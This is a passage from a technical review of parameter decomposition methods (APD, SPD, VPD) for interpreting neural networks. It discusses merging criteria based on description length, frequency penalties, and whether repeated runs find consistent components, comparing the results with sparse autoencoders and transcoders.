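Now suppose that both groups have rank one and are important at $s$ positions each. Let $\mathrm{co}$ be the probability that one is important given that the other is. They are important together at $\mathrm{co}\cdot s$ positions, and each is important alone at $(1-\mathrm{co})\,s$. Substituting these numbers gives the rule that Bushnaq and colleagues state:

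$$\alpha<\frac{\mathrm{co}}{1-\mathrm{co}}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

This derivation counts the merged group as important at every position where either group is important, which gives $(2-\mathrm{co})\,s$ positions. That agrees with their definition of a group's importance. Their formula for the change in length, however, uses the number of positions where both groups are important. This is probably a notation error, because taken literally, the formula would make every merge shorten the description, even for parts that the network never uses together.

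The table shows how often two such parts must coincide before they merge.

| $\alpha$ | Minimum co with 10,000 parts | Minimum co with 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

VPD's decomposition of the small language model has about 10,000 live subcomponents. At $\alpha=1$, two of them merge into one part if they coincide a little over 13% of the time, while at $\alpha=10$ they must coincide about 60% of the time. These thresholds also depend on the number of other parts, because each index takes more bits in a longer list.

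The rule is stricter for parts that differ in frequency. Suppose one subcomponent is important at every position and another at 1% of positions. Merging them saves 0.13 bits per position on average but adds $0.99\,\alpha$, so they merge only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.13. Above that, they stay separate even though the rare one is never important without the common one.

The change in $k$ can matter for rare parts. VPD uses 205 subcomponents per position on average, and each merge shortens their indices by about 0.03 bits per position in total. If two subcomponents are each important at 0.5% of positions and never together, merging them at $\alpha=1$ adds only 0.01 bits of unneeded rank per position, so the full formula merges them although they have nothing in common. This happens because the code gives every part an equally long index. A code with shorter indices for common parts would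 save only one bit per use by merging these two, and would keep them apart at any $\alpha$ above 1.

### What the coefficient stands for

In the APD paper, $\alpha$ is the number of bits used to report one attribution, but this doesn't explain why the receiver would want a separate number for each rank-one piece. In the comments on Apollo Research's post, an author suggested that the receiver might be studying how causes pass through the network and want the shortest summary that takes little computation to unpack, but the author wasn't satisfied with this answer.

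Bushnaq and colleagues later gave $\alpha$ a different meaning, based on two kinds of receiver. The first receives descriptions for a whole dataset, so it gets all the components once and then needs only their indices. The second receives the description of a single input on its own, so it needs the weights of every component that input uses. The coefficient $\alpha$ expresses how much we care about the second receiver compared with the first. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that short descriptions of single inputs are easier to understand, and that using the same sets of components on many inputs makes the explanations easier to combine.

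This is a better reason for counting rank, but it doesn't supply a value for $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ keeps its original meaning, the number of bits per attribution, then 8-bit attributions make it 8, and two parts merge if they coincide more than 55% of the time. If $\alpha$ is instead the number of bits needed to send a rank-one piece of an MLP's first matrix, it is 30,720, because the piece has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers at 8 bits each. Parts would then have to coincide 99.98% of the time, so almost nothing would merge.

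Bushnaq and colleagues instead chose $\alpha$ by working backwards from the merging rule, starting with a threshold for how often two parts should coincide. They tried several clusterings and used one in the paper. The researcher therefore decides how much overlap makes two parts one, and the formula applies that decision consistently. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune $\alpha$ carefully and that a better grouping may exist. Improving the grouping was not a priority because the single subcomponents were already fairly interpretable, and they rarely used the groups in their analysis.

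The algorithm also counts overlap only within a token position. In an induction head, the query and key subcomponents may never act at the same position, because the query subcomponents act at the current token and the key subcomponents act at the earlier token it attends to. The algorithm therefore can't detect that they work together. Counting overlap over whole texts would join them, but it could also join many unrelated parts that are active in the same texts.

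### Why rank one is not simple enough

Grouping can only make parts larger, so the subcomponents have to be small enough to begin with. Even a rank-one matrix can contain several independent circuits, so it is not always the simplest possible part.

Bushnaq and colleagues take an example from *Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025). Gibson divides each layer into blocks of neurons and runs exactly one small circuit on each input. The input specifies two blocks, and the signal alternates between them from layer to layer while a large negative bias switches off all the other blocks. The version that Bushnaq and colleagues describe fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, in groups of eight that share the same starting or target neurons.

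Circuits that start from the same neuron all read the same direction $v$. If they write to directions $u_1,\dots,u_8$, their matrices add up to

$$u_1v^\top+\dots+u_8v^\top=(u_1+\dots+u_8)\,v^\top,$$

which has rank one again. Only one circuit runs at a time, so each input needs one subcomponent whether there are eight subcomponents or 64. The penalty on causal importance is the same either way and gives no reason to separate the circuits.

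Something similar seemed to happen in language models. Some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming activations pointed strongly along the read direction and another when they pointed strongly the opposite way. VPD therefore adds a penalty on how often each subcomponent is important. For a subcomponent that is fully important at $n$ positions in a batch, this frequency penalty is proportional to

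$$n\log_2(1+n).$$

In the language-model experiment, the coefficient of the logarithmic term was half that of the importance penalty. Each use of a subcomponent therefore added $1+\tfrac12\log_2(1+n)$ units to the loss, where $n$ is the number of positions in the batch at which the subcomponent is important. If the 64 circuits occur equally often, each occurs at 512 of the batch's 32,768 positions. A subcomponent containing eight circuits is then important at 4,096 positions and adds 7 units per use, while a subcomponent containing one adds 5.5, so the loss now favours separating them. A unit was 0.0002, so a subcomponent at 5.5 units had to lower the reconstruction loss by about 0.001 at each position where it was important to offset its penalty.

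The penalty per use also depends on the batch size. Doubling the batch size roughly doubles $n$, which adds about half a unit to the penalty for each use. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the two penalties interact and need tuning together. If the coefficient on frequency is too low, VPD tends to find fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated roles.

### The argument for a logarithm

Their theoretical argument for the logarithm concerns numerical precision. If we store each weight in a subcomponent with $b$ bits, rounding changes the weights by an amount proportional to $2^{-b}$. If this error matters only where the subcomponent is important, the total damage over a dataset is proportional to $n$, the number of positions where it is important. To keep the damage below a fixed limit, $b$ must grow with $\log_2 n$. For example, if the damage at each position grows with the square of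 the rounding error, a subcomponent that is important four times as often needs one more bit per weight. If we describe the weights again for every input that uses them, we get a term proportional to $f\log_2 f$, where $f$ is the subcomponent's frequency.

The argument assumes that an error of a given size does the same damage in every subcomponent and on every input where it matters. It also depends on the receiver we have in mind, because the factor $f$ in front of the logarithm would disappear if we sent the weights only once. The argument doesn't determine the coefficient either. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the form of the penalty was "largely motivated by empirical iteration", and they aren't confident that it is the best choice.

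The precision argument favours more numerous, rarer parts, but a different way of counting bits would favour fewer, more common ones. An efficient code for naming parts, like the one used for SAEs, gives common parts short names. Splitting one part into eight equally common parts makes each name three bits longer, while the frequency penalty falls by 1.5 units per use. Both methods measure description length, so the MDL principle alone can't determine which to use.

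The frequency penalty can also split a mechanism that arguably should stay whole. Suppose a network applies one rule to both English text and computer code, whose activations lie along perpendicular directions. A rank-one subcomponent that reads both directions can be divided into two, one for English and one for code. Each can be removed on the other's inputs, so the split passes the ablation tests. It leaves the importance penalty unchanged and lowers the frequency penalty. Clustering would probably keep the two separate as well, because they are never active on the same input. The split would be correct if the original subcomponent had contained two unrelated circuits, but the loss doesn't distinguish that case from this one.

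The importance penalty does discourage splitting a mechanism into pieces that act together, though not into pieces that act at different times. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with the penalties used for SAEs. With a squared penalty, an SAE can halve the penalty by replacing one latent of strength 1 with two identical latents of strength ½. If SPD splits a needed subcomponent in two, the network still needs both pieces in full, so each has an importance near 1 and the penalty doubles.

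### Rank depends on the layers

Rank is a property of a matrix, so a component's total rank depends on how the network's matrices are arranged in layers. Suppose a network computes a function with ten neurons in one layer. The weights that read the input for this function can form a single rank-one piece. If another network computes the same function with five neurons in each of two layers, its input weights need one such piece per layer. With 1,024 components and $\alpha=8$, these weights take 18 bits in the first network and 26 in the second. Inserting an identity matrix into a network also adds rank without changing the function.

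Braun and colleagues would prefer a measure that ignores such differences. They expect APD to find components that span several layers, but less easily than those confined to a few. They suggest this may also explain some of APD's errors on the hand-built network, where the simplicity penalty may have been too strong for weights that were alone in their layer.

The later grouping step doesn't remove this dependence, because it sums rank over all matrices. It can join pieces in different layers that always act together, but the resulting component has a higher rank and merges less readily with others. With $\alpha=10$ and 10,000 parts, two equally common components of rank one merge if they coincide 60% of the time. If each spans two layers and has a total rank of two, they must coincide 75% of the time to merge.

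Braun and colleagues mention a variant of the local learning coefficient as a possible replacement for rank. This coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, and measures how freely the weights can vary without harming performance. It depends on the region of weights near the trained ones where the loss is at most $\varepsilon$ higher. If the volume of this region shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$ when $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the coefficient is $\lambda$. In simple cases, a direction along which the loss rises quadratically contributes ½, and a direction that makes no difference contributes nothing. A "weight-refined" version varies only some of the weights, so it could measure the complexity of one component.

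This definition is attractive because it doesn't mention matrices or rank. But the measure would depend on the data, since the loss does, and it may not give the same value for a computation in one layer and an equivalent one in two. Braun and colleagues call the idea speculative. SPD was partly inspired by the same theory, but the learning coefficient describes small changes to the weights, whereas SPD requires that an unneeded subcomponent can be removed completely. Neither SPD nor VPD uses the coefficient in its loss.

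### Which description should be short

SAEs are meant to give a short description of a network's activations, and parameter decomposition is meant to give a short description of the weights the network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that interpretability needs a short description of the computation itself, which neither method quite targets. They call the description length of the weights a proxy and say they have no reason to believe that restricting rank and penalising frequency are the best ways to find simple parts. How to measure the simplicity of a part's computation in general remains an open problem.

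A single ReLU neuron shows how the two lengths can differ. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to the neuron's input and another subtracts 1. Together they give an output of 0, but separately they would give 1 and 0, so we can't explain the result by adding their separate effects. We could if the subcomponents fed different neurons. The weights take the same number of bits in both cases, but when the subcomponents share a neuron, the explanation must also describe how they interact.

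Bushnaq and colleagues measured such interactions by checking which subcomponents strongly affect the same neurons at the same positions. In the first layer's MLP, most pairs interacted little. Many of the strong interactions were between members of the same group, or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer, where the fewest subcomponents stayed live, had especially many interactions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that its decomposition is partly pathological. They stress that the measure is crude and doesn't show how much an interaction affects the output. Still, the first layer's result suggests that short descriptions of weights may often lead to manageable descriptions of computation.

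### Reporting a curve instead of choosing a setting

Choosing a single setting may be unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a sliding scale for importances, in which a function would predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent starts to matter. A single decomposition could then supply the curve of best trade-offs that Sharkey expected.

VPD's fractional importances already allow a little of this, though raising the cut-off from 0 to 0.5 adds only 0.08 to the cross-entropy. How robust the explanation must be matters more. For one prediction of a closing bracket, Bushnaq and colleagues found an explanation with 14 subcomponents, which worked when they removed everything else but failed when an adversary chose what to remove. An explanation trained against an adversary had 162, though it was for the same bracket two tokens earlier in the text. Both explanations can be useful,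 and reporting the whole range would be more informative than reporting either number alone.

A sliding cut-off, however, changes only how many parts are listed. Training has already fixed the boundaries of those parts, using particular penalties on importance and frequency. One could also report the grouping for every value of $\alpha$, but lowering $\alpha$ can rearrange groups as well as merge them, so this may not remove the need to choose a scale.

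Suppose a decomposition has 10,000 parts, including three rank-one parts A, B and C. A is important on 100 inputs, B on those 100 and 120 others, and C on 50 of A's inputs. By the merging condition above, joining A and B saves 1,329 bits in indices and adds $120\,\alpha$ bits of unneeded rank, while joining A and C saves 664 bits and adds $50\,\alpha$. The shortest description joins A with B and leaves C separate at $\alpha=6$, but joins A with C and leaves B separate at $\alpha=12$. No single hierarchy contains both groupings, so different points on a curve over $\alpha$ can group the parts in incompatible ways.

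How much the choice of $\alpha$ matters depends on the network and its data. If nearly all pairs of equally common rank-one parts coincided either less than 10% or more than 95% of the time, every value of $\alpha$ from about 0.75 to 125 would merge the same pairs. If many pairs fell in between, the grouping would depend on $\alpha$. Testing this would require a careful sweep over $\alpha$, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not carry out.

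## Whether repeated runs find the same parts

Repeating the method on the same network should produce the same decomposition if that decomposition is canonical. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD several more times on their four-layer language model, sometimes changing the number of subcomponents it could use and sometimes only the random seed. The number of parts it found hardly changed with the number of subcomponents available, but the parts themselves differed a good deal between seeds.

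### More capacity, about as many parts

The main decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, and the other runs had room for half, twice and four times as many (19,456 to 155,648). All of them ended with between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same, so VPD did not keep the count down by making either worse. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

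The main decomposition is one of these runs. Its count here is lower than the 9,972 live subcomponents given in an earlier section because the two counts define "live" differently. The 9,972 are the subcomponents whose average causal importance is above one in a million, while the capacity test counts those that activate at least once in a million tokens. The test presumably ignores very small importances. Importance never exceeds 1, so if any importance above zero counted as an activation, all 9,972 would pass the test. A subcomponent with an importance of 0.01 at one token in a thousand averages ten in a million, but it never activates if the cut-off is 0.1.

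Bushnaq and colleagues prefer average importance for this purpose, because meaningless small activations make it hard to choose a cut-off. Still, the count stayed flat over an eightfold range of capacity, which a badly chosen cut-off is unlikely to produce.

This is a good result for VPD. Zhang and Wang had argued that a dictionary with spare latents should leave them unused, and VPD does, even though the frequency penalty can reward splitting a mechanism that should stay whole, as the previous section showed. The test doesn't show what happens with too few subcomponents, because even the smallest run had almost three times as many as it used.

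The parts could also change while their number stays the same. To look for splitting directly, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that parts write to in runs of different sizes, and counted a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. They found that 57% of the latents in the 4,000-latent transcoder had more than one match in the 32,000-latent one, but only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest.

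The 2.7% is weaker evidence against splitting than the flat count, because a subcomponent with no match can't have several. Subcomponents from different VPD runs are generally not very similar. Between seeds, the best match for a write direction has an average similarity of 0.48, just under the threshold for a match, so many subcomponents probably had none.

### What changes with the seed

Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD five times with different seeds and did the same for four kinds of transcoder, each with 4,000 latents. They compared the runs using MMCS, which matches each part in one run to the most similar part in another. For VPD, they also measured MMCS before training, which shows how much similarity arises by chance.

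| Parts compared between seeds | MMCS | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| VPD, write directions ($U$) | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| VPD, read directions ($V$) | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| VPD, whole rank-one matrices | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| VPD, grouped components | 0.32 | – |
| Transcoders, trained locally | 0.81 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained locally | 0.61 | – |
| Transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 | – |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 | – |

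The figure for whole matrices looks much worse than the figures for single directions, but this is mostly arithmetic. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ of $UV^\top$ is $U_iV_j$. If we multiply two such matrices entry by entry and add everything up, the sum factors into one part for $U$ and one for $V$, so

$$\cos\big(U_1V_1^\top,\;U_2V_2^\top\big)=\cos(U_1,U_2)\,\cos(V_1,V_2).$$

Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.53 in each of their two directions therefore have a similarity of 0.28 as matrices. Chance similarity shrinks in the same way, so the 0.28 is over 20 times its starting value, while the 0.48 is about four times its starting value. Transcoder latents are best compared with VPD's single directions, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. In that comparison, VPD is slightly more consistent than transcoders trained end to end and much less consistent than most of those trained locally.

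An average of 0.28 could mean that every subcomponent reappears in a distorted form, or that about a quarter reappear exactly and the rest not at all. SAEs are closer to the second case. Paulo and Belrose found that latents divide into those with a close counterpart in the other run and "orphans" with none. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the MMCS, the share of latents that have a match above 0.7, and the share that meet a stricter criterion, matching in both encoder and decoder. The same figures for VPD would be more informative than the average alone.

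Local training gives the most consistent transcoders, which isn't surprising, since Braun and colleagues saw the same contrast between their local and end-to-end SAEs. Bushnaq and colleagues added a loss on hidden activations to VPD in one run, which reduced the error in those activations from 0.41 to 0.33. They normally leave this loss out because reproducing the activations perfectly would also mean reproducing the noise from superposition.

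High agreement between runs is not enough to make parts canonical. The locally trained transcoders agree most across seeds, but they are also the ones whose latents split when the dictionary grows. Training repeatedly on the same loss can produce similar parts each time even if the network has no such parts.

Comparing seeds can still reveal a bad decomposition. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights and found far fewer stable latents than in the trained model. Agreement between seeds can therefore distinguish trained networks from random ones even where readability scores do not.

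Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how important their own result is. Neural networks are easy to train partly because many different settings of the weights work well. There may likewise be "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all of them mechanistically faithful. They would like decompositions to agree between seeds, but they think mechanistic faithfulness is probably closer to what matters. If such a space exists, no improvement in training will make VPD produce a single decomposition, and it becomes important to know how its decompositions differ.

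### The identity matrix as a tie

The simplest way for answers to differ is a tie inside one mechanism. Take a layer that copies two numbers, so that its weight matrix is the 2×2 identity. For any angle $\theta$, let $u=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$ and let $w=(-\sin\theta,\cos\theta)$ be the direction perpendicular to it. Then $uu^\top+ww^\top$ is the identity. At 0° and at 45° this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
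\qquad\text{and}\qquad
\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose every input is either (1, 0) or (0, 1). The split at 0° needs one subcomponent per input and the split at 45° needs both, so the importance penalty is twice as high for the split at 45°. With these inputs the two splits are no longer tied, and every successful run should return the split at 0°.

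Now suppose the inputs point in all directions equally often. Nearly every input then needs both subcomponents, so the penalty is the same for every $\theta$. (Pairs that aren't perpendicular can also add up to the identity, but their pieces are larger, so slightly more inputs need them.) Two perfect runs can therefore return pairs that are 45° apart, whose directions have a similarity of 0.71 and whose matrices have a similarity of only 0.5. Over random angles, these similarities average 0.90 and 0.82, respectively. The two runs agree if we add each run's subcomponents together, since both sums are the identity.

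Ties in more dimensions lower the scores further. For an identity matrix, two random sets of perpendicular axes give rank-one pieces with an MMCS of about 0.28 in 16 dimensions and about 0.13 in 50. Such ties occur in toy models, including the network that computes 100 functions. SPD split that network's output matrix into 50 subcomponents that are active together, and Bushnaq and colleagues noted in 2025 that these need not line up with any particular directions. Two perfect decompositions of the matrix could therefore have subcomponents that barely match.

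Ties alone probably don't explain the similarity of 0.28 in the language model. They could if the typical subcomponent belonged to a mechanism of about 16 dimensions, but then grouping should have raised the similarity a great deal, because at any finite value of $\alpha$ the grouping algorithm merges subcomponents that are always important together. Grouping raised the similarity only to 0.32.

The grouped figure doesn't settle the question, because real ties are more complicated than this. In 16 dimensions, many inputs will be nearly perpendicular to some of the axes and hardly need those pieces. Fewer inputs then need the pieces together, and whether the pieces merge depends on $\alpha$, which Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune carefully. Their algorithm also chooses each merge partly at random from the few that shorten the description most, so it might group even identical subcomponents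 differently in two runs.

One could test for ties without grouping subcomponents by summing the important subcomponents of a matrix for each input and comparing the result with that from another run. This sum depends little on how a mechanism is divided. If the sums agreed closely but the individual subcomponents did not, ties would explain the difference. If the sums also differed, the runs would have identified different weights as the ones the network uses on that input.

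### Equal optima, incomplete training or a poor measure

Apart from ties, other decompositions may minimise the loss equally well. Training may also stop before it reaches the minimum, at a point that depends on the seed. Or the runs may have found the same parts, but cosine similarity does not detect the match. These explanations lead to different predictions, and studies of SAEs have tested some of them.

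If many optima are equally good, all runs should reach the same loss, and it should be possible to move between solutions without raising the loss. Gerasimov and colleagues built a case where equally good optima at least partly explain why runs differ. They generated activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. A latent for one of the 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane as a whole fairly consistently. Much as with the identity matrix, the data determine a subspace but not the directions inside it.

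In a more extreme example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) gave every latent a random starting direction and kept its cosine similarity to that direction at 0.8 or higher throughout training. On Gemma 2 2B, one such SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the same kind of SAE trained without the restriction. The restricted SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones on interpretability and causal editing. A different seed would have given the latents unrelated starting directions, and they would have stayed near those instead. Very different dictionaries can therefore get nearly the same scores, so either many dictionaries are good or the scores are a poor measure of whether a dictionary is good.

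If runs disagree because training is incomplete, longer runs should agree better, and the runs with the lowest loss should agree best. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between SAEs to the many local optima of the loss, and found that longer training increased the overlap. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to ten billion tokens, the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8%, so more training seems to remove only some of the disagreement.

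Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other architectures recovered almost none, though they explained about two thirds of the variance. Since TopK could find the known features, the other architectures' failure is not evidence that the data lacked a correct set of parts. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common features.

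Larger dictionaries also overlap less between seeds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports that 91.8% of latents have a match in another seed at a width of 512, but only 54.5% at 32,768. The widest SAEs also had twice as many active latents, which may explain some of the drop, since Paulo and Belrose found that having more active latents reduces overlap. When they compared nine SAEs with 32,768 latents each, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had good explanations, so a single run misses interpretable latents that another would find. VPD doesn't fill its spare capacity, so its seeds probably disagree for a different reason.

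For VPD, incomplete training is a serious possibility. Ablations chosen to do damage can still wreck the decomposed model, so VPD is some way from meeting its own requirements, and it is too early to treat its five runs as five optimal answers. Comparing their final losses would be an easy first check. Other checks would be to continue a run for much longer, or to start a new run from a slightly disturbed copy of an old solution and see whether it returns to that solution.

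Testing the third possibility, that the measure is poor, requires comparing what the parts do. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) did this for SAEs on two vision models. Li removed a latent from the model's activations, separately removed its closest counterpart from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half as large as the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the width of the SAE, and none passed when Li shuffled the pairs.

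Similar directions don't guarantee similar effects. Li made copies of the SAEs that kept every latent's output direction but exchanged the rules for when latents activate. The paired directions then had a similarity of exactly 1, and again no pair passed. Li also compared what two latents add at the layer where they act, using an error of

$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

Here $c$ is the similarity of the output directions, $\rho$ is the similarity of the activations over all image patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their sizes. When the activations are identical, $\rho$ and $r$ are both 1, but a direction similarity of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, still leaves an error of 0.6. A pair passes only if its error is 0.25 or less, so counts of matched latents may be too high.

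In Li's experiments, parts with dissimilar directions seldom had the same effect. A simple rule predicted that a pair would pass if its output directions had a similarity of at least 0.96 and its input directions at least 0.71. The rule was wrong for at most 3.4% of pairs in each setting. So at least for SAEs, cosine similarity probably doesn't understate agreement between runs by much.

The same test would be easy to run on VPD, since its subcomponents are pieces of the same weights. One could subtract a subcomponent from the original network, do the same with its closest match from another run, and compare how the predictions change. In a tie, the individual subcomponents would fail this test, but the whole group would pass if removed together. If subcomponents passed despite low similarity, the similarity measure would be at fault.

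### Agreement on chosen inputs

Targeted decomposition, which looks only for the subcomponents that chosen inputs need, gives more consistent results. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested this on the two lines of Python code that import numpy and pandas. They paired the subcomponents from two runs with different seeds by the similarity of their whole matrices, then compared the read and write directions separately. The read directions were highly similar in the two runs. The write directions also agreed well, though somewhat less so in the query and key matrices.

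Vigouroux and Sharkey think the exception is probably due to what they call drift. An attention score depends on how well a query matches a key. If a decomposition applies the same rotation to the directions that its query and key subcomponents write to, the score stays the same. The adversarial ablations should prevent this, because a rotated key must also work with the original queries, but some drift seems to remain. They expect drift between the two matrices of an MLP as well. Drift would lower the similarity in particular matrices and directions, so breaking down VPD's 0.48 and 0.52 by type of matrix would show how much it contributes.

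They also checked nested targets by decomposing the model for two lines together and then for one line at a time. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both lines together, 69 had a close match in the single-line decompositions. This is encouraging, because a method that produced arbitrary parts in each run would be unlikely to give so many matches.

The narrow target may produce much of the agreement. The two target lines have three tokens each and share the first, so each weight matrix receives only five different activation vectors. With so few, ties are more likely to be broken, as they were when all inputs to the identity matrix lay on its axes. In the toy model with an identity matrix, targeting a single feature leaves only one way to divide the matrix, while targeting three features again allows several. A narrow target is also easier to train on, so the improvement could instead come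 from more complete training. To test these explanations, one could widen the target step by step, train each decomposition until its loss stops falling, and check whether runs with different seeds begin to disagree.

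## Privileged decomposition or the observer's choice in the loss

Even if every run of VPD returned the same parts, the loss could still be responsible for them, because all the runs share it. The people who build these methods haven't settled whether the parts are the network's own. In the interview about APD, Filan asked Sharkey whether the method approaches a true decomposition that already exists or, on a "constructivist" view, just finds the nicest one available. Sharkey was undecided. Somebody who designs a toy network has a decomposition in mind, and can call an equivalent one worse if it has more parts or more complicated ones. But Sharkey wasn't sure that even the designer's decomposition should be called the ground truth.

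### The case for a privileged decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues make the most direct case. A transcoder replaces part of the network with a wider layer, which can carry out computations that the original architecture can't. Researchers therefore need some idea of the computation's form before they choose the replacement. Parameter components always stay within the original architecture, and any combination of them is a set of weights the network could have had. Bushnaq and colleagues call the components "just a different set of coordinates" for the network's parameters. They think this lets researchers find the computation's form without guessing it in advance.

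The ablation tests also don't refer to any human concepts. Nobody has to know what a subcomponent is for, since the labels come later. The subcomponents can cut across units that a person might have chosen. For example, VPD's attention subcomponents typically span several heads.

If the method had invented the parts, we might expect editing them to be a poor way to change the network. Bushnaq and colleagues manually edited one subcomponent in the third layer, which is active on the first character of emoticons and hardly anywhere else. They replaced the direction it writes to with one that makes the model predict the letter "o", so that emoticons turn into surprised faces. For comparison, they trained small low-rank changes to the same matrix on examples of the desired behaviour. A change trained on 10 examples disturbed the neighbouring tokens less than the manual edit did, but was no better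 on text in general. A change trained on 947 examples was better on both.

The edit shows that the subcomponent gives some control over one behaviour. But Bushnaq and colleagues picked this behaviour because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. Ordinary training also worked better when it had enough examples. The experiment also can't show that a different split of the same matrix would have worked less well.

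The comparison with coordinates can also support the opposite view, since coordinates are a standard example of something an observer chooses. An ellipse's equation is simplest when the axes lie along its longest and shortest diameters, but a circle has no such directions. Staying within the architecture ensures that the candidate decompositions are all coordinates for the real weights, but whether one set is clearly better depends on the rest of the loss.

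### Choices inside the loss

Sharkey told Filan that researchers have to be opinionated about what makes a good explanation, and that faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are the properties he and his co-authors consider reasonable. Turning these properties into a loss requires more specific choices:

| Choice | In VPD | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data distribution | Text like the model's training data | The data, if we accept the training distribution as the standard; otherwise the observer |
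| Measure of change in the output | KL divergence between next-token predictions | Partly the network, which outputs probabilities; the observer decides how to compare them |
| Ablated state | Zero | The observer, though zero is the natural choice for parts that must form a sum |
| Strength of the adversary | A few steps of gradient ascent, with masks shared between texts | The observer |
| Measure of simplicity | Rank one in a single matrix, plus a penalty on frequency | The observer, together with the developers who arranged the weights in matrices |
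| Coefficients | Tuned by experiment | The observer |

Sharkey considers the dependence on data unavoidable, because what a network does depends on its inputs. He wants the decomposition of a large model to stay the same if someone reorders the training data or uses a large enough subset, but he expects it to change if the subset is unusual enough. That standard seems fair, because it lets a decomposition depend on the kind of text a network processes but not on the particular sample of documents.

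How the loss measures change in the output determines which effects are too small to count. Suppose a subcomponent raises the probability of a rare word from one in a million to one in ten thousand. Removing it changes the predictions by a KL divergence of only about 0.0004. In VPD's language-model experiment, a fairly rare subcomponent had to improve the reconstruction loss by about 0.001 to offset its penalty, so this one would count as unneeded. But removing it also changes the word's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, by 4.6, which gives a squared error of 21. A loss based on logits could keep the subcomponent. Someone studying ordinary prediction would probably prefer the KL divergence, but someone looking for rare but dangerous outputs might not.

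Using zero as the ablated state is also a choice. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that researchers who ablate activations must decide whether to replace them with zero, an average or a value from another input, and that ablating weights avoids this decision. But researchers who ablate weights still have to choose what replaces a subcomponent's contribution. Suppose that contribution to the next layer is always between 9 and 11. Replacing it with zero removes about 10 on every input, so the subcomponent is probably important everywhere. Replacing it with its average of 10 changes the result by at most 1, so by that standard the subcomponent may never be important.

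Zero is the better default for weights because, if the parts have to add up to the weights, the obvious way to remove one is to leave it out of the sum. But Bushnaq and colleagues also suggest decomposing only the change that fine-tuning makes to a model. Ablating every part would then restore the earlier model instead of setting all the weights to zero. The same final weights would have different parts, because the decomposition would describe what fine-tuning added instead of how the whole model works.

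Defining a mechanism as something the network uses on some inputs and not on others is also a choice. Researchers have explained in detail how some small networks learn to multiply the elements of a mathematical group. Sharkey thinks all the mechanisms in such a network may be active on every input, in which case APD would return the whole network as one part, and he accepts this consequence. A mathematician could still divide the computation into steps, but they would not be parts in the sense used in parameter decomposition.

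### Many explanations of one small network

With enough freedom, researchers can find a very large number of explanations that pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) counted them in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then looked for circuits, which are subsets of the neurons and connections that still give the right answers when everything else is removed.

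They found 85 perfect circuits. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations, which gave 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average and 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match by changing those neurons' activations and checking whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

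When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Choosing the sparsest explanation didn't single one out either.

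Méloux and colleagues tested each circuit by removing everything outside it at once. Parameter decomposition requires the output to survive the removal of unneeded parts in any combination, which should exclude many of the 85 circuits. To see whether it would leave only one explanation, call a set of parts safe on an input if the output stays the same whatever happens to the parts outside it. If the parts' contributions to the output add up, the only smallest safe set is the set of all parts with nonzero contributions, because removing any one of them alone would change the output.

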